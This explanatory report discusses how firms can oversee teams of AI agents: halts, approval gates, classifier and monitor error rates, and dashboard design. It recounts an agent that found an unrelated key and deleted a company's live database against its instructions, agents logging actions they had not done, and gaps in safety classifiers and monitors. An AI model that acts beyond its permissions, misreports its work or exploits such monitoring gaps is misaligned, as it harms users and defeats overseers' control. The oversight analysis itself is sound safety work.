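The first sign of the fault came at 8:01 am, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 emails that named the old code in an error message. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes to fix the fault at almost no cost. But it hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

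When trading began, senior staff noticed a large number of positions building up in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account but had not connected it to anything that would stop orders. By the end, the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. At the average pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. The screen staff used to monitor risk raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures became inaccurate.

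Staff therefore noticed the problem quickly and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't easily tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians looked for the cause while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old code too.

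A rule that stopped the server before anyone diagnosed the fault would have prevented most of the loss. Knight could have used a simple rule, because another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have exposed the fault almost at once. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this server. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

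### Can a stop make things worse?

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Regulators also revised the limits for the whole market. Trading now halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

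The market-wide limits halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An industry group that reviewed the halts, the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, concluded that they had calmed the market "without causing harm" and recommended keeping the same thresholds and halt times. The evidence is limited because nobody can know how prices would have moved on those days without a halt.

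The main objection is that a stop can worsen a rush to sell. Traders who expect a halt soon have a reason to sell before it, and their selling pushes the price towards the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. The finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument in 1994, and events in China in January 2016 seemed to support it. A new rule there halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a few minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that night, four trading days after introducing it.

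China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first stop, everyone could see that the second was close. The US thresholds are six and seven points apart, which may be one reason the 2020 halts went better. But prices in China were also falling for other reasons, so we can't blame the rule for the whole collapse.

Agents might also rush to beat a limit. If the shop's helpers know that the team is allowed only 50 more changes today, they may submit unfinished work. The shop could reduce this incentive by giving each helper its own allowance, or by slowing the team gradually as it approaches the limit. A firm would have to test whether its own agents rush in this way, since agents don't lose money when a deadline passes and may not behave like traders.

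### Layered controls on 1,000 agents

No researcher steered the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so the controls also had to work without a researcher. Martin and colleagues combined three kinds of control because they judged that no single kind is enough to contain a team of agents.

The first was isolation. Each agent's sealed workspace was its own small virtual machine, whose only outside connection was a gateway to the Claude model, the shared collection of proof files and the shared database. Separate machines were also necessary for practical reasons. When the researchers had tried running about 100 agents on a single machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

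The second was a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that screened commands and file edits. A separate monitor later reviewed every action the team had taken. This review could not prevent harmful actions, but a harmful action in a sealed machine has few ways to hurt anyone, so finding it afterwards may be soon enough. At the shop, the money would already be gone by the time of such a review.

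We can't tell from the finished proof how often the classifier was wrong in this run. If the agents issued no bad commands, a classifier that would have let every one through would have looked equally successful. The nearest available figures come from a similar classifier in Claude Code, which can approve commands in a person's place. Forkast reports that that classifier blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and let through about 17% of overeager ones, meaning actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

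Suppose a large team issued a million commands, 100 of them overeager, and its classifier made errors at those rates. It would block about 4,000 harmless commands and let 17 of the overeager ones run. An engineer who spent 45 seconds on each blocked command would need 50 hours to review the harmless ones alone. The firm would probably have to let the agents find another way to do the work or accept that some of it would stop. It would also need a second safeguard, such as isolation, against the 17 overeager commands the classifier missed.

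### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model has got online. A central system can also halt any such job within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system, which connects jobs across the company's research computers. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how a halt works. AI monitors check the supervised model's reasoning and actions. If they find a possible problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, they send its identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as ended. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check its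 permission and reject the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the servers keep a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

If Control Room breaks, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. It avoids the danger of a stop button failing unnoticed, but a fault in the control system can then halt all the research that depends on it. At the shop, failing closed would hold up every customer's refund while someone repaired the monitor, which may be acceptable for an hour but probably not for a week.

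Refusing output stops the model from choosing new actions, but a program that an agent has already started may keep running. A firm that wants to stop refunds therefore needs to block the payments as well as the agents.

The 35 seconds also begin only after somebody or something has decided to stop the job. OpenAI has limited how long people can spend deciding on serious alerts. SecurityWeek reports that responders must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Knight lacked this kind of rule, which makes people stop the system even if they haven't understood the fault. But the 1,000 agents in the example would take 360,000 actions in 30 minutes, so the monitors have to pause the most dangerous jobs by themselves. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

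There appears to be no public figure for how often these monitors stop a harmless job or miss a harmful one. This matters because even a halt that works perfectly would be of little use if the monitors rarely triggered it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports results for an earlier monitor, which watches long-running agents and can pause a session. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, OpenAI caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and it judged all those it missed to be of low severity. It gave no rates, and a test on known failures can't show how well the monitor would catch new ones.

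### Who may restart the agents, and on what evidence

An agent team that has been stopped should usually stay stopped until a person lets it continue. How much that person needs to know first depends on why the team stopped. A market pause, by contrast, ends after a set time because buyers and sellers can correct the price themselves.

When OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents pauses a session, the user reviews it and may resume it if the alert was false. This is reasonable for a single session in which nothing has happened yet. OpenAI was stricter after the misbehaviour that led it to build the monitor. It paused all internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model further and added safeguards. It restored limited access only after replaying the earlier cases, and kept monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes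 further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run of this type. OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation, but accepts that they are not yet as rigorous.

At the shop, the engineer could restart the team herself if crossing a threshold had triggered the pause and it turned out to be a false alarm. If wrong refunds had gone out, someone who doesn't lose a bonus when the project is late should decide whether to restart. The lead agent shouldn't be able to lift the stop in either case, since it may have accepted the same mistake as its helpers.

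Before restarting, that person would need to know what caused the fault and to have confirmed it from a source outside the team, such as the provider's manual. She would also need a list of everything built on the note, because correcting the refund code alone would leave the error in the tests, and fresh agents would pick it up if they read the old notes. If the cap on refunds should have caught the fault but failed to trigger, the shop should repair it before any agent handles payments again.

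She could then ask the engineer to repeat the conditions that led to the fault and see whether it came back. One clean run wouldn't be enough, because agents can behave differently each time, a weakness OpenAI also notes in its own replays. If a fault still occurred in one run in ten, a single test would miss it 90% of the time. The shop would need 29 clean runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. It could do these runs with the dummy payment service, then let the new code handle a few real refunds a day under a low cap. It would raise the cap only once the amounts matched the bank's records.

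## Choosing which actions wait for a person's approval

A cap on refunds can block a bad payment, but somebody has to decide beforehand whether the shop should delete its old customer database. At 70% utilisation the engineer has 42 minutes an hour for all such decisions, so the firm has to be selective about which actions wait for her approval.

### How to sort the actions

A firm can choose which actions wait for a person's approval by asking whether it can undo them, how far their effects reach, how uncertain the agent or checker is, and whether a person could judge the request in the time allowed.

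An action counts as reversible only if someone has tested a way to undo it and can use it before the harm spreads. Restoring the agents to an earlier state often isn't enough. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by agent teams. According to that analysis, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, and in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't bring back money or emails that have left the company.

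The reach of an agent's actions is easy to underestimate because small actions add up. An agent that may refund up to 500 euros at a time without approval could pay the same customer 400 euros twice, so the limit should also cover the total.

Uncertainty is harder to measure, since the helper that wrote the note about cents showed none. An automatic checker can also be wrong about what the user agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* analyses, Claude Code's classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Teams of agents make this problem worse, because a helper receives the lead agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks each task when the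 lead agent assigns it.

If a request takes an hour to judge but the action can wait only ten minutes, the engineer cannot judge it properly before signing off. The firm should then make the action smaller, slower or reversible, or forbid it.

Here is how six of the shop's actions come out:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Uncertainty | Can the engineer judge it in time? | Arrangement |
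|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft file | Yes, in seconds | One helper | Low | Yes, but she needn't | Goes ahead |
| Post a fact for other helpers | Only until they build on it | The whole team | High without a source | Only with the provider's manual | Goes ahead if software finds the fact in the manual |
| Pay one refund | Rarely | One customer | Low if it matches the bank's record | Yes, if there are few | Goes ahead if it matches and is under 500 euros; otherwise waits |
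| Release new refund code | The code, but not the payments | Every customer due a refund | High, since the tests may share its mistake | Yes, with sample refunds beside bank records | Waits for consent |
| Email all customers | No | Every customer | Moderate | Yes, in minutes | Waits for consent |
| Delete the old customer database | Only from a separate backup | The whole firm | High, since something may still use it | Yes, over several days | Waits for consent, then a week's delay |

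If a typical day brings three releases at 20 minutes each, four large refunds at three minutes each and one email at five minutes, the reviewer would spend 77 minutes on approvals. If she reviewed all 120 requests an hour from the 20-agent team, she would have 12 hours of work for each eight-hour day.

The note about cents did the most damage in the shop, but she would probably have approved it if asked, because it looked fine. Anthropic's automatic mode might also have let it through as an ordinary edit to a project file. That mode lets agents read and search freely, and edit files inside the project because version control (software that keeps earlier versions) can reverse the edits. A classifier judges most other actions, using more than twenty rules against things like mass deletion, disabling logs and skipping review on shared systems. These rules are a useful starting list for a firm.

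### Consent and veto

Under a consent rule, an action waits until the engineer approves it (human in the loop), while under a veto rule it goes ahead unless she stops it (human on the loop). The two rules give the same result if she reads every request in time and judges it equally well under both, but they differ when she is busy, asleep or unsure.

Suppose the engineer gets to 60% of requests before the deadline and recognises 80% of the bad ones she examines. With a veto, she stops 48% of the bad actions and the other 52% go ahead. With consent, only 12% of the bad actions have gone ahead by the deadline, because the requests she hasn't reached are still waiting, but these include 40% of the good actions.

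Requiring consent is better when waiting is safe and a mistake would do serious harm. A veto suits actions where delay would cause harm. For example, an agent that notices wrong refunds going out should be able to freeze payments without waiting until morning for permission.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe two modes. In semi-automatic mode, which the slides treat as management by consent, the crew responds to the system's queries. In automatic mode, which they treat as management by exception, the system fires without the crew's input, and the crew can only step in to stop it.

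On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer had very broad criteria for recognising missiles that home in on radar, and the descending Tornado met them. The Patriot's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

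They could learn very little in that minute. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault its own crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. Everything they could check agreed with the computer, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust it.

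The inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they believed a missile was heading for them, so waiting didn't seem safe. An American investigation concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", followed the rules and were not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

Accounts differ on whether the crew had to approve the launch or could only veto it. The MIT slides say people believed the shootings happened in automatic mode, but the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. (The ministry also calls the battery "autonomous", but by that it means cut off from headquarters.) If the ministry is right, the crew had more than a veto, because the missile would not have launched without them. A veto in the same minute would have been even less useful, because they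 had no reason to use it.

A Patriot later destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, that US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the main combat phase and that two of these hit allied aircraft. That is 18% of engagements, but the figure leaves out the allied aircraft that crews tracked and did not fire on.

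Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misidentified targets, but the crews' training, which was largely rote drills, didn't cover this. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, recommended giving operators more control and including surprises in their training. But a crew facing dozens of missiles can't deliberate over each one, and the board acknowledged that the largely automatic protocol was "a design that would be needed for heavy missile attacks", as quoted by MIT Technology Review.

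The shop's engineer would be in a similar position if she had a minute to object to a release that had passed every test. Her objection would be only as good as the information she could get in that minute from a source other than the agents. Unlike the Patriot crew, she can usually wait without putting herself in danger, so the firm should give her more time.

### How carefully people approve

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and that many had stopped paying attention. Some had switched the prompts off. Anthropic built the automatic mode mainly for this last group, as a middle ground between constant prompts and no protection.

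By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic got better evidence by having 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session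 and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Another reason to repeat the experiment elsewhere is that Anthropic sells the product that did better.

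Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This comparison is weaker, since users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users probably just wanted something different, but a plan is at least easy to compare with what one wanted. Plans seem to be what people read most carefully, so it is unfortunate that Claude Code's team feature approves helpers' plans automatically.

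### Lapse of care or sensible delegation?

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps than new users, but they interrupt more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%, according to the copy of the study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

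Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which people stop checking each action beforehand and instead step in when something needs correcting. One engineer, Kai, seems to delegate this way and to sort his work by how far its effects reach. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, he uses automatic mode for all of his own coding but goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's change for him.

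A less flattering explanation is that people got tired of clicking to approve actions. The Decoder plays down the rise in interruptions, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give Claude longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt, and an interruption may only add a detail the user forgot. The study doesn't show whether people interrupted when Claude was about to do damage.

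Among people who stop reviewing each of an agent's actions, some are probably delegating and others have probably stopped paying attention. Someone who chooses which work to watch is delegating. Someone who approves every prompt without reading it has stopped paying attention, even though her firm's records show more human approval. Interrupting an agent works only when harm develops slowly enough for a person to notice, so someone who no longer approves each step needs another safeguard against a deletion that takes seconds.

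### How companies ration autonomy

Many companies limit how much an agent does before a person steps in. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers of 86 agent systems in use or on trial. Developers of 60 of these systems reported how many steps the agent took before a person intervened. The number was at most ten for 68% of the 60 systems, and fewer than five for 47%.

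A step limit is crude, because ten file searches count the same as ten payments. The interviews describe finer controls. One team's agent could read the live system and write bug reports but not change anything. Others tested an agent's changes in a sealed environment first, gave it only the permissions of the person it worked for, or required approval at critical steps. Two teams had a second model score its confidence in each answer. They sent experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones, which could reveal mistakes the scoring had missed.

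Many systems can also tolerate the delay of waiting for consent, even though agents act quickly. In the same survey, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could work in the background.

Pan and colleagues collected the answers between April and November 2025, mostly through their professional networks. They warn against reading them as fixed rates. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the typical number of steps is probably higher now.

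### Sending doubtful work to a person

How much review a firm needs depends on how well it can tell an agent's good work from its bad work. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. Answers above a threshold went through, and the rest would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

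reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

The researchers set each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The target was 76% reliability, and a system passed only if its result was high enough that it was unlikely to be due to luck.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
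| Share of answers sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The systems were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 was better at marking its wrong answers as uncertain. The formula implies that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. A firm with 1,000 audits a day would need 96 more reviews with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5, which is a full day's work for one person at five minutes per review.

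However, Chatrath and colleagues only assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and nobody reviewed the answers. The assumption also means that no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. Because the 90% figure is untested, the last row of the table matters more. If tired reviewers got only three-quarters of cases right, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target but GPT-5.4 would not.

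An agent's stated confidence also has to vary to be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels, and no usable threshold short of reviewing everything met the target. The method also can't catch errors the agent is sure about. The helper that posted the note on cents would have reported high confidence, so a firm should also review a random sample of confident work and require a person's approval for the most dangerous actions, however confident the agent is.

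### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jeremy Crane, was watching from his computer. He told Aquino (2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*) that the incident took nine seconds.

The agent, made by the company Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent assumed the deletion would affect only the test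 environment, but it wiped the live database and the backups stored with it.

The next morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars, but PocketOS's clients had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. Railway recovered the data, and Crane had it back by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

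Railway had a safeguard on its website, where anyone who deleted a volume had 48 hours to undo it. But when a program sent the same instruction directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately and permanently. A Railway employee explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), after another customer lost a volume on 13 April. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that after the PocketOS deletion the company extended the 48-hour delay to instructions from programs.

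A firm that judged this action by the website alone would have classed it as reversible, so a firm has to check every route an agent could take to an action. An approval gate is safest at the service that carries out the action, because an agent can't avoid it by choosing another route. The agent's instructions also prohibited destructive commands, but nothing enforced that rule.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. That would probably have helped here, as long as the message was clear. The command contained the word "volumeDelete" and a long string of characters, but nothing to show that the volume held live customer data. Someone who thought the agent was cleaning up a test environment might well have approved it. A better request would have included the database's name, when it was last used and the date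 of its newest separate backup.

### Should people stop approving steps?

Some people think the overseer should set bounds in advance and leave the individual steps to software. The tester experiment supports this approach. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Requiring a person to approve every step would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted that person all day.

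Others hold that some actions should always need a person's approval, and Anthropic partly agrees. It made automatic mode the default but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. The classifier missed 17% of overeager commands, but that figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That is too high to rely on the classifier alone when an agent tries to delete a database.

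Responsibility is another argument for requiring a person's approval. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, says that "the only accountable entity is the human being" (quoted in Aquino). This is a good reason for a person to make the most serious decisions, but a poor one for collecting approvals, because by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, someone who couldn't have understood a request isn't responsible for its consequences.

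The evidence against having people approve individual steps comes from long runs of technical prompts, most of them harmless. It applies less to a weekly request that states what will be lost, includes evidence from outside the team and can wait until tomorrow. No study here measured how well people judge requests like that. They may still miss a rare bad one, and having the engineer write down her own view first might help. But requiring her consent to delete the database would take perhaps an hour over the whole project, so the rule is worth having even if she catches only some of the mistakes. The same rule for editing files would take hours every day, and she would learn to approve requests automatically.

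The shop also has to protect its list of actions that need consent. By August, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Each of those choices changes what needs approval, and people tend to make them when they are busy and annoyed. The shop could let the engineer propose removing an action at any time, but require a colleague's agreement and wait until the next day to make the change. The agents shouldn't be able to edit the list at all.

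## Designing displays and alerts for many agents

The shop's engineer now approves only a few actions a day. Her agents' other actions go ahead unless she notices a problem, which depends largely on what her screen shows. The software already records every message and file change, so the firm has to decide which to show her and when to interrupt her.

### What to show at each level of awareness

People who run several agents often watch them in separate text windows. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who sometimes has seven open at once. He writes that this works but is a poor interface, because it is hard to see how far along each agent is or how a decision in one window affects the work in another.

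Agents can produce a lot to read even on a small job. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) cite a team of five agents that had to find the two US cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words, which would take 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Passi and Singh want displays to be "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning that they show the cues a person needs to recognise a failure while there is still time to act.

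Endsley's three levels of situation awareness help in choosing those cues. Here is what the engineer might see at 5 pm, two hours after the helper posted its note about cents:

| Level | In a scrolling log | In a view built around the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: what is happening | The latest of several hundred messages | Nine helpers working, two waiting and one finished; one new shared fact about currency units |
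| Comprehension: what it means for the goal | The note, if she scrolls back far enough | The note cites no source, and both the refund code and its tests rely on it |
| Projection: what will happen next | Only what the helpers happen to mention | New refund code pays out from 11 pm, in six hours; a customer due 40 euros would receive 4,000 |

The centre of this view could be a map of the job, with boxes for the checkout page, refunds, customer records, tests and release, and lines between the parts that depend on each other. Clicking on a box would open the transcripts for that part. A list beside the map would show each fact the helpers share, its source document and the files that use it. Another list would show only departures from the plan, such as a helper editing files outside its task or three helpers waiting for each other. The top of the view would show the next few irreversible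 events and the time left before each.

The software should build as much of the display as possible from records of what the agents did. If it logs which files a helper opened before changing another, it can draw many of the dependencies without asking the helper. It can get the time of the next payout from the schedule. It can't calculate the intervention window for a fault that nobody foresaw, so the display should show "unknown" there rather than a reassuring number.

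The sample refund is probably the most useful item, because an engineer who has never read the provider's manual can still see that 4,000 euros is wrong for a customer who paid 40. But the software has to get the figure by running the new code against the provider's own test service. If it took the figure from the helpers' tests, which share the mistake, the screen would show a refund that looks correct.

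### Do people decide better when they see the reasons?

Researchers call an automated system transparent if its supervisor can see what it is doing, why, and what outcomes it predicts. Jessie Chen and colleagues turned Endsley's levels of situation awareness into a model for designing displays that provide this information. The first level shows the system's goals and current actions, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

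In 2016, Mercado and colleagues tested displays that showed different amounts of an automated planner's reasoning to people who managed uninhabited vehicles on its advice. People used the advice more accurately when they saw more of the reasoning, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

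Tatasciore and her co-authors ran a similar experiment with 131 students. Each student chose between two vehicles for 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display gave only the importance the system attached to factors such as fuel. For the other half, it also gave the system's calculations and their predicted effects. These are the results for students who saw no information about the system's confidence:

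| | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Over 100 missions, a typical student would make about 82 correct decisions with less information and 86 or 87 with more, but would follow bad advice about seven times either way. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting good advice, while an overseer's main job is to catch bad advice.

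Results from other experiments conflict. Tatasciore and her co-authors cite one by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with more information rejected less of the bad advice. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments, including at least one in which people got better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Overall, they found a trend in favour of transparency, and it increased workload in only two of the experiments. Twelve of the 17 tested students or other people without experience of the job, so the results may not carry over to experts.

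The review also suggests that the location of information matters. Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. When information about the automation appeared next to the equipment it controlled, among other changes, operators detected more problems and reported less workload. In a later experiment, separate displays showed the activity of an automated agent that ran the whole plant, and operators detected fewer problems with those displays than without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant. The later agent was also more complex, so the separate displays may not be the only cause. Still, the results are a good reason to put the helpers' activity on the same screen as the refunds.

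The form of the information probably matters too. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, more transparency made people faster and lowered their workload, which the researchers attribute to using icons and graphics where earlier studies had used text. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that additional information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. The shop's display might therefore suggest an action, such as "hold refunds", next to the evidence for it, though this carries some risk of automation bias.

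Most of these experiments involved one automated adviser. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), people worked with several automated agents. Adding agents raised people's workload and lowered their situation awareness, while adding transparency did the opposite. A more transparent display may therefore offset some of the effects of adding agents.

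### Tests with AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have begun to test displays for monitoring AI agents. One tool, VibeTrace, turns a coding agent's record into a chart of linked steps. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) showed 20 people extracts from real coding sessions and asked ten multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. With the chart, people answered 95% of questions correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the ordinary text log.

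That is a large improvement, but each question told people what to look for, while an overseer first has to notice that something is wrong. The researchers also built the tool they tested, and the extracts came from sessions with a single coding agent.

VibeTrace also lets a user return to an earlier step, correct the agent there and continue without losing the work before it. This would help the shop if the engineer caught the bad note early, but returning one helper to 3 pm doesn't change what the other helpers have already read. Eight expert users gave the tool an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Yan and colleagues also tested whether corrections improved later work, using simulated feedback from a fixed script. The agent's success rate on new tasks rose only from 65% to 68%.

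*DiLLS* (2026) tested layered summaries of agent teams' work that let people start with the plans and then move down to actions and individual operations. With the layers, people found more failures and agreed more about what had gone wrong. Without them, people found an average of 2.25 failures in the time allowed and often got stuck in the details of single operations.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people. The agent browses the web and lists its steps with summaries. In the first study, people asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent hadn't found the price for a child and had estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them arrived at the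 right answer.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays and asked people to use them to check answers. People spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to the process.

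The third study tested a display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the old one. Finding an error took them 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The study had only 12 participants, so all of these differences are uncertain. If the rise in confidence is real, a firm can't judge a display by how confident its overseers are.

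### When agents summarise their own work

An agent could cut the engineer's reading to almost nothing by writing a summary. At 5 pm, the shop's lead agent might report: "Refund code finished. Amounts are in cents, as the provider requires. All 60 tests pass." The lead would be honestly reporting what it believed, but the summary would repeat the mistake as fact and leave out that nobody had checked the manual.

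Agents can also be wrong about their own actions. In one of the Microsoft sessions, the agent logged that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

The requirements list in the third Microsoft study was designed with the same weakness. It showed a green tick when the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks helped make people overconfident. A tick at the shop should therefore mean that software has checked a refund against the bank's record, and a helper's own claim should look different on the screen.

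In separate interviews with Yan and colleagues, 12 developers and designers also doubted that agents' summaries were reliable, and preferred evidence of what the agent had actually done. Passi and Singh go further, calling an agent's explanation of its own reasons a poor substitute for an audit because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

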